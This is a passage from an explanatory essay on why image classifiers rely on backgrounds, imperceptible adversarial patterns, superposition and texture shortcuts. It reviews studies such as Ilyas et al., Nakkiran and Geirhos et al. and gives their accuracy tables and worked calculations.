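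| Share of the image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by 17 points when the object filled a quarter of the image and by 34 points when it filled a sixteenth. The object's size mattered much more than its position. Moving a small object to the corner lowered accuracy by 9 points on its own background and by 5 on a random one, and moving a large object made little difference.

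These losses probably overstate the reliance on background. The pasted rectangle includes some of the original scene, which matches its own background better than a random one. The test also has no control with a different background from the same class. Some random backgrounds still contained other objects, and naming one of them is a different mistake from inferring an object from scenery.

However, the small objects were still clear enough for a network to recognise many of them. After further training on pasted images with an equal mix of sizes, positions and backgrounds, a ResNet-50 recognised 54.6% of the small, centred objects on random backgrounds and 62.3% on their own. Part of this gain may come from adapting to pasted rectangles, but the objects contained far more information than the original network had used.

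Better accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee less reliance on the background. A modern training recipe raised another ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy on quarter-size objects in the corner of a random background from 46.6% to 36.4%. The recipe mixes and partly erases training images, which Fatima and colleagues suggest may strengthen background cues.

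### Do networks trained on captions still depend on it?

Captions describe many more things than a fixed list of classes does, so a network trained on them might separate objects from their surroundings better. CLIP learns to match images with captions and can then label a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a landbird". *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, images that combine cut-out birds with land or water backgrounds. CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% over land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water.

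The background affects these networks' confidence as well as their answers. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, on Waterbirds. They let the models decline to answer when the two highest class scores were close together. When the cutoff was meant to let the models answer about 80% of images, they answered one combination of bird and background 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. Swapping the background behind the same bird also changed the gap between the two scores. A user who relies on a model's confidence to catch its mistakes would therefore be relying partly on the background.

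Other tests use real photographs, which avoids the problems of pasting. *SwordBench* (2026) describes one, CounterAnimal, which shows 45 kinds of animal in usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model in the original test lost more than 5 points in unusual surroundings.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) doubt that the background explains this loss, because the two sets of photographs also differ in pose, viewpoint and distance. They hid groups of image patches from CLIP to see which ones supported its answer. By this measure, only about 6 to 7% of its errors on CounterAnimal came from the background, with little difference between the two sets. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

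Their method may undercount background errors. The cat's body could support "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally, with the grass determining which one the model picks. Hiding patches would then show that the animal mattered most, although changing the grass would correct the answer. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing program to place objects from each of 33 classes in 20 kinds of surroundings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. The program may have altered the objects a little, so the scene may not account for all of this loss.

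The background can matter even more when the label describes an action. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames that placed a person from one video in the setting of another. Out of 400 possible actions, CLIP named the one that belonged to the background in 15.1% of cases and the person's own action in 4.3%. However, a single frame shows little movement, so the person's action was harder to recognise than the background's.

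Caption training seems to help somewhat. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more resistant to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better. But the CLIP model that Bersch and colleagues tested also became less accurate with distance. Fatima and colleagues tested a transformer trained first on captions and then on ImageNet labels. Its accuracy on small, centred objects fell from 44.8% on their own backgrounds to 7.2% on random ones, though the training on labels may have contributed to the drop.

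### When is the background a good reason?

Researchers call a feature a spurious cue if it correlates with a label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Such a cue can still be evidence for the label. Grass, for example, makes the label "cow" more likely. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) dispute the common assumption that such cues are harmful and that networks should ignore them. In one of their examples, CLIP labels a tightly cropped car "plug" but recognises it in the full image. In another, CLIP recognises a cropped apple but labels it a tennis ball when the surroundings are included. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong.

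People use context too, and probability theory says that they should. Suppose an animal is either a cow or a camel, and that its appearance and its surroundings provide independent evidence once we know which it is. The odds are then

P(cow | image) / P(camel | image) = prior odds × (evidence from the animal) × (evidence from the scene),

where each kind of evidence is the probability of what the image shows if the animal is a cow, divided by the probability if it is a camel. Say that the two animals are equally common, and that sand appears behind 2% of cows and 80% of camels. Sand then multiplies the odds by 2/80, or 1/40. If a clear view of the animal favours "cow" by 10,000 to 1, the answer is still "cow" by 250 to 1. If a blurred view favours it by only 4 to 1, the answer becomes "camel" by 10 to 1.

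Both answers are reasonable as long as sand is associated with camels. On a beach where cows graze, it isn't, and the second answer is wrong. By the same calculation, small objects are more vulnerable because they provide weaker evidence of their own. A failure on a large, clear object is more worrying. Xiao and colleagues note that people easily recognise most ImageNet objects and infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, though they did not test people on their images.

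Ignoring the background need not reduce accuracy much. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 73.2% on ordinary photographs, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the originals. But a network trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class scored only 75.0%, so most of the loss came from training on pasted images and only about 2 points from the lack of useful backgrounds. This may not hold for harder images or finer classes. Janouskova and colleagues instead propose labelling the object and the full image separately, weighting each answer by how clearly its image region shows an object, and choosing the more confident one.

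Relying on the background is a fault when its link with the label does not hold where the network is used, as happened at the new camera sites and the outside hospital. It is also a fault when the task is to identify the object itself, even if the link holds. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows that pneumonia is common there and needs to know whether this patient has it. Biologists checking whether bobcats have reached a new valley cannot use a network that infers the species from the valley. Water, however, is still a good reason to label a building a boathouse.

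## Do networks use patterns that people cannot see?

Someone who suspects that a network relies on grass or fur can look for it in the photograph, but this does not work if the pattern is too faint to see. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. To make one, a program calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then adjusts the pixels slightly to make a wrong label more likely, and repeats the process while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Each step is much like a step of training, except that the program adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

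Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, but none after the researchers altered them slightly to mislead it. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image could be at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, the largest allowed change is 0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.009 per value, less than 1% of the range from dark to bright.

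### Useful features and robust features

Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as errors that better networks would no longer make. Ilyas and colleagues argue that some of the alterations change patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

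E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst small change:

E[inf_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where "inf" means the lowest value that any permitted change δ can produce.

Suppose that +1 means "dog" and −1 means "cat". One feature averages 0.8 for dogs and −0.8 for cats, so its correlation with the label is 0.8. A permitted change to the image can shift this feature by up to 0.1, which still leaves a correlation of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the feature is both useful and robust. A second feature averages 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, but a permitted change can shift it by up to 0.5. It is useful on ordinary images, but the worst change lowers its correlation to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so on average it then indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using the second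 feature.

These definitions do not mention people, so "non-robust" does not mean "non-semantic". Grass behind a cow is non-semantic but robust, because a faint change to the image cannot remove it. Conversely, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of patterns that people can name, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A faint change might disturb the network's response to the whiskers even though whiskers are good evidence of a cat.

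### Training on images with the wrong labels

To show that the alterations contain useful information, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else that could help it:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
3. They altered the image imperceptibly to make the network give it the target label.
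4. They replaced the image's own label with the target label.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The table shows how often networks trained on it labelled ordinary test images correctly. Restricted ImageNet consists of nine groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

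| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups are dog breeds. If the test images have the same proportions, always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, although nothing in the altered training sets would teach a network to do that.

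The fixed rule is the harder test because a network could learn from these images to label anything that looks like a cat "deer", which would be wrong for every ordinary cat. But the new network learned more from the invisible alterations than from the visible animals. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label that such a rule would give only 16.2% of the time.

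The researchers repeated the experiment with alterations designed against a network they had trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network relies mainly on robust features, which small changes cannot reverse. This time the new network learned the visible rule, following it for 65.5% of the ordinary images and giving the correct label for 5.8%.

The alterations in the main experiment must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. Networks with other designs could learn from the same images, so the alterations do not simply encode the first network's weights.

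The experiment shows that such patterns are enough to label many images. It does not measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when it labels an ordinary photograph. The network trained to resist adversarial examples still labelled 90.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust features are enough to label most of those images.

### Very fine detail

The relabelling experiment does not show what the invisible patterns look like, but some of them may be fine detail. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low spatial frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high ones make up the changes from one pixel to the next. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses a Fourier transform, which calculates the strength of each wave, to split an image into one made of the waves below a chosen frequency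 and another made of the rest. The paper argues that CNNs exploit the high-frequency image, and that this differs from memorising the training set because some of the detail also predicts the labels of new images.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from their high frequencies alone. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this is another case of networks learning from data that looks meaningless to people.

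*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) measures how much each frequency band influences a network by removing the bands from an image one at a time. In a CIFAR-10 example, the middle and high frequencies affected the network more than the low ones did, and the image looked almost the same without the most influential band. This is only one image, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

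People can see some high-frequency detail, such as whiskers and the sharp edge of an ear, so a network that uses high frequencies may be using a semantic pattern. To establish that people cannot see a network's cue, researchers would have to test them on the same filtered images.

Fine detail may be the best evidence for some tasks. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) discusses networks that tell generated pictures from real ones, partly by high-frequency differences that people can hardly perceive. An explanation can mark where these differences are, but a person looking there sees nothing unusual. The paper proposes smoothing the detail away or training the network to ignore it. This would make the explanations easier to follow, but they would describe a different network, which might be worse at detecting fakes.

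### Leaked cues and plain errors

In the random version of the relabelling experiment, the new network may have learned partly from visible features. The random labels have no connection with what the original pictures show, but altering a picture towards "deer" may make it very slightly more deer-like in ways that people would recognise if the change were larger. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a simple classifier on the altered images, using only features he could prove to be robust. It labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, well above chance.

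Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of the accuracy than he suggests. He also calls his estimate a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features might reveal more leakage. On the images with fixed labels, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance, as expected, because a faint trace of "deer" cannot outweigh a clearly visible cat. The fixed version is therefore much better evidence for useful invisible patterns, and Goh accepts that such patterns could explain most of its result.

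Other adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random weights, still classified them correctly. These alterations fooled the first network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Alterations made by the standard method fooled a new network 82.5% of the time.

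Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The table shows how often the new networks gave the correct label for ordinary images and how often they gave the label predicted by the visible rule. One limit restricts the total change, as in the original experiment, and the other restricts the largest change to any single value.

| Alterations used in training | Correct label | Label predicted by the visible rule |
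|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Standard, limit on each value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed to fool one network, limit on total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Designed to fool one network, limit on each value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The alterations that fooled only one network taught the new networks nothing useful about ordinary images. The second row shows that, with a limit on each value, even the standard alterations had less influence than the visible animals. This qualifies the original result, because how much a new network relies on the invisible patterns rather than the visible animals depends on how the researchers made the alterations.

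Nakkiran also constructed a task with no subtle patterns to exploit, in which a network must distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones. He gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a network until it fitted almost all the labels. Memorising the wrong labels made the network so fragile that a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse its answer for almost any test image, although a simple brightness rule would have resisted changes of up to 0.9.

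Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, so the remaining question is how many do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an alteration to an image changes the responses of four other networks trained in the same way as the target. It divided this change by the usual difference between images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the alteration also affected the other networks, which suggests that it changed a useful pattern. A value near 0 suggests that it exploited an error specific to the target. Very small alterations often exploited such errors, while most larger ones changed useful patterns.

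Slightly cropping, rotating, flipping or recolouring the images also affected the two kinds of alteration differently. Standard alterations kept their effect about 95% of the time. With alterations designed to fool only one network, that network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. However, the measure assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same patterns, so it would count a useful pattern as an error if only one of them had learned it.

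### Do the patterns matter to other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern which helps only networks trained on labels is a shortcut and carries little information about the thing pictured. They used another kind of training set designed by Ilyas and colleagues. For each original photograph, a program takes an unrelated one and changes it until it produces nearly the same activations in a network's last layer as the original does. The changed image is given the original's label. If the network is an ordinary one, the changed image still looks mostly like the unrelated photograph, but a new network trained on such images labelled 87.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

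Li and colleagues trained networks on these images in four ways: with labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the worst method reached only 31% of its usual accuracy. When they made the images with a network that resists adversarial examples, the worst method reached 79%.

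Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs that were trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design. This supports the idea that it is mainly networks trained on labels that rely on these patterns.

Poor results from networks trained to fill in patches or remove noise do not show that classifiers fail to use these patterns. The results are partly expected, because both tasks train a network to model what is visible, and most of what is visible in these images comes from the unrelated photograph and has no connection with the label. A pattern can therefore be useless for reconstructing a picture and still be a cause of a classifier's answer.

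### When features share the same units

Another explanation of adversarial examples starts inside the network. A feature in this sense is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular combination of units that become more active together. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, it represents more features than this by letting their directions overlap. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

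readingⱼ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose that feature j is absent but overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. If two of those are fully present, they add 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the reading, which the network can learn to ignore. If someone alters the image so that all 50 are faintly present, at a strength of 0.2, they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. The reading is now the same as if feature j were fully present.

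Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, makes networks easier to fool. They used small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition.

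Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained a second network to reconstruct ResNet-18's activations from a small number of features at a time. This worked better for versions of ResNet-18 that resisted attacks, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last stage of ResNet-18, images altered by a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images did. But the researchers could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 to test whether this made it harder to fool.

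In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlap between a network's features to predict which alterations should work. In an artificial task, the predictions closely matched the attacks that a standard program found. When the network had as many units as classes, so that no overlap was necessary, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

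The results for image classifiers were less clear. The researchers passed all of a vision transformer's information about a CIFAR-10 image through a narrow layer before calculating the ten class scores. With only two units in this layer, the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other class scores well (a correlation of 0.89), but the network labelled only 58.7% of images correctly. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation reached 0.79 when the researchers greatly strengthened a common training setting that keeps weights small. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but is not the only possible cause.

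Superposition might also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that the alterations faintly activate many features useful for recognising the target class, and that the new network learns from these. The new network starts from random weights, so it would also have to arrange its features similarly to the original network. Stevinson and colleagues found that strong correlations in the data can produce similar arrangements. In their artificial task, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% with uncorrelated inputs to 98% with strongly correlated ones.

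### Explaining a cause without a name

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network computed. This is too general if some of those features are faint versions of whiskers or blue sky, which an explanation could name, but it holds for any pattern that has no name. An explanation method limited to a list such as "ears", "fur" and "whiskers" must either leave out such a pattern or attribute its effect to something on the list.

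Superposition creates a different difficulty, because an answer might result from small contributions by hundreds of features. Even if every feature had a name, few people would understand the answer any better after reading a complete, accurate list of them.

Adversarial examples make it easy to notice when an explanation leaves out a pattern that people cannot see. If an invisible change to a photograph switches the network's answer from "cat" to "deer", the ears, fur and whiskers stay the same, so they cannot explain the new answer. In an unaltered photograph of a cat, the invisible pattern and the whiskers may both support "cat". An explanation that mentions only the whiskers then seems complete, and people have no reason to doubt it unless they measure how much of the answer it leaves unexplained.

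## Why do networks learn these patterns?

The loss falls whenever the network gives the correct label a higher probability, whatever pattern in the image caused the change. The BagNets, the networks trained on backgrounds alone and the relabelling experiment show that photographs contain many patterns that predict the label but that nobody would accept as a reason for it. This explains how a network can learn such patterns, but not why it would rely on them more than on the object's shape, which also predicts the label.

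Shortcut learning is when a network relies on a feature that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails elsewhere. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that "shortcut" and "spurious" are largely synonyms, though "spurious" often suggests a badly constructed dataset and "shortcut" a feature that a network picks up easily. Which features are easy to pick up depends on gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting the network's weights.

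### Two signals that are always right

Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It receives a texture signal of 3y and a shape signal of y, so both always indicate the right class, but texture is three times as strong. The classifier multiplies the signals by weights w_T and w_S and adds the results. The margin m is this score times y, and measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero:

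m = 3w_T + w_S, loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The slopes of the loss are

∂loss/∂w_T = −3g and ∂loss/∂w_S = −g, where g = 1 / (1 + eᵐ).

Each training step therefore adds three times as much to w_T as to w_S. Both weights start at zero, so w_T = 3w_S throughout training. The margin is 3 × 3w_S + w_S = 10w_S, and texture supplies nine tenths of it. If an image combines the texture of one class with the shape of the other, the model classifies it by texture, because the texture term is 9w_S and the opposing shape term is only w_S.

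A classifier that used only shape would also label every training image correctly. Gradient descent produces one that relies mostly on texture because changing the texture weight lowers the loss faster than changing the shape weight. Texture also dominates if it consists of nine separate signals of strength 1 and shape is a single signal of strength 1. All ten weights then grow equally, so texture again supplies nine tenths of the score.

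Pooling can create such a difference in strength. Suppose that a filter for fur responds with strength 1 at 30 of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last feature maps, and a filter for ears does so at 2. Pooling averages these responses to 30/49 and 2/49, so fur reaches the final layer 15 times as strongly as ears, even if both are equally reliable. In a real network, training also changes the earlier layers, which could amplify the response to ears, so the calculation describes only the start of training.

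Training can favour a strong signal over a weaker one that is more reliable. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always predicted the correct label. Another was ten times as strong but right only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier labelled all the training examples correctly. On new examples, where the strong input was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even though the first input still predicted every label correctly.

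On data like these, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that give every example at least a given margin. A small weight on the strong input is enough for most examples, and the classifier can memorise the exceptions from their noise. Puli and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that it rises again when a margin becomes too large. This pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear problem, only the perfect input can provide that. The changed losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, so the usual loss is part of the cause.

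### Simple features come first

In the two-signal example, both signals are available from the start. A deep network has to build its own detectors, and it may need more steps to build one for an elephant's outline than one for wrinkled skin. By then, the training images may change the weights very little. The factor g is 0.5 when the margin is 0 but about 0.007 when the margin is 5, so an image that the network already labels confidently by its texture changes the weights about 75 times less than one it is unsure about.

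*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect in a small network that had to separate two groups of points on a plane. In one arrangement, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisation methods and a different network design did not change this.

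Simplicity bias is the preference for features that need only a simple rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour needs only a simple boundary but fails on polar bears, while shape could be almost perfect but needs a complicated boundary.

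One test of how strong the preference is used images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four CNNs, including ResNet-50, learned to label these images perfectly. Replacing the photograph with one from a random class had no effect on their answers, while replacing the digit in the same way reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had ignored the photographs, although GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

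The digits were slightly more reliable than the photographs, so this test does not completely separate simplicity from accuracy. Shah and colleagues fully separated the two by giving networks artificial data with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features that each allowed 100%. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple feature, they reached 100%. These were fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, so the result did not depend on convolution.

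The implications of simplicity bias for photographs are less clear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments use partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. In the digit experiment, the simple feature was also a shape. Simplicity bias therefore predicts a preference for texture only where texture is the simpler cue. Nobody can yet check this for photographs by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate, for example, cats from elephants.

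### How predictive and how available

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable but had a larger amplitude. They then compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would.

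When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on this shortcut even if it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it, but adding a single layer that sets negative sums to zero, as CNNs do, was enough to produce it. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified, very wide network, this operation creates a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

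The result for linear networks is compatible with the two-signal example, which assumes that both signals are always right. Under that assumption, larger weights always lower the loss, so there is no best setting, and the strength of the signals determines the outcome of training. If the signals are sometimes wrong, very large weights raise the loss, so there is a best setting, in which the weaker signal gets a larger weight to compensate.

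The researchers found a similar preference in images. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable indicator. This could help explain why backgrounds and textures influence networks, since they often cover more of an image than any single part of the object.

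They also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, where the bird was a reliable cue for 99% of the images. As the background became a better predictor of the label, the network made many more errors on birds in front of the wrong background, far more than the best classifier would. The researchers infer that the background is more available than the bird. This explanation would be circular if the network's preference for the background were the only evidence of availability. But they also made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of scenery or removing the background's colour, and the network then recognised more of the birds.

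The two properties are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which uses its own measure of availability, reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label increases. Most of the birds in Waterbirds are landbirds, and this imbalance also acted as a shortcut. A network can do well by favouring "landbird" before it has learned anything from the bird or the scenery.

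### Training on repainted photographs

If networks rely on texture because it is predictive and available, they should learn something different when texture no longer predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by rendering each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This made the brushwork and colours almost useless for predicting the label, but mostly preserved the larger contours. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs.

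The network that learned contours from repainted pictures also performed much better on the other network's kind of image. It had the correct label among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on ordinary photographs managed only 16.4% on repainted pictures.

To check that the repainting had removed local texture, the researchers also trained BagNets on the repainted pictures. With 9-pixel patches, top-five accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary photographs. They conclude that a network must combine information over long distances to classify the repainted pictures. However, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9%, so fragments of contour are enough for about half of the pictures. This may be why networks trained on repainted pictures recovered only partial silhouettes in the tests by Islam and colleagues and improved little on the visual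 anagrams.

The network trained only on repainted pictures was also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its first guess was correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then again on photographs reached 76.7%. The first network's lower accuracy probably has more than one cause, since it had never been trained on ordinary photographs. But texture is useful evidence on ImageNet, and training a network only for accuracy there does not discourage it from using texture.

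### Crops, colours and training tasks

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for causes less artificial than repainting. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter. CNNs can therefore learn shape easily when only shape predicts the label, but the experiment does not show which cue they rely on when both do.

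A standard step in ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. The rectangle may cover as little as 8% of the image. A crop from a dog's flank keeps the fur and the breed label but loses the dog's outline. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on crops from the centre instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

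They also altered the colours of some training images, blurred them and added noise. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. The third and fourth columns give the share of all cue-conflict images for which the answer matched the shape and the texture, respectively.

| Training | Shape bias | Matched shape | Matched texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
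| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + altered colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes to more of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so the network had become better at using shape, not just worse at using texture. Its accuracy on human sketches of ImageNet objects also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%.

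Changing the training task had smaller effects. In one version, ResNet-50 learned to tell whether an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the researchers then trained a classifier on its features. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training on labels. This was mostly because its answers matched the texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%), while they matched the shape about as often (14.2% against 13.5%). Another task, which rewards similar activations for altered versions of the same image, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. Training on labels with the same alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the task.

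Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested the effect of convolution itself by comparing ResNet-50 with a version that used attention instead and was trained with the same settings. The shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. The comparison was well controlled, but each attention step covered only a small neighbourhood, so the result does not show how attention over the whole image would affect shape bias.

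In their last experiment, a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50's last feature maps could identify the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%. After global average pooling, it identified the shape less often. Pooling may therefore discard some usable information about shape, but it also left the classifier with 49 times fewer numbers to work with, which could account for part of the drop.

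### An infant's view of the training images

A later experiment changed the order of the training images as well as their appearance. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) processed photographs to imitate how human sight develops from birth to age 25. Early in training, the images were blurred, had weak colours and lacked low-contrast detail, and these limits gradually eased. On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 34% to as much as 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than standard training (65.0% against 63.0%). The method also raised shape bias in eight other designs, including CNNs and transformers.

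The contrast limit contributed more to the shape bias than blur did. When the researchers tested the three limits separately and in every combination, the contrast limit alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone gave 41%. They suggest that strong contrasts mainly carry an object's overall structure and weak ones its texture. Putting the stages in random order gave a clearly lower shape bias than the natural order. This fits the idea that the features a network learns first leave less for later ones to contribute, although the experiment did not measure that directly.

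Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose elements together form an abstract shape, much as clouds can form a face. A standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images, one trained on repainted photographs in 14.3%, and one with the strongest developmental training in 36.2%. The last network was still wrong on most images, but it had the same convolutions and pooling as the standard one.

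### Is the bias built into the architecture?

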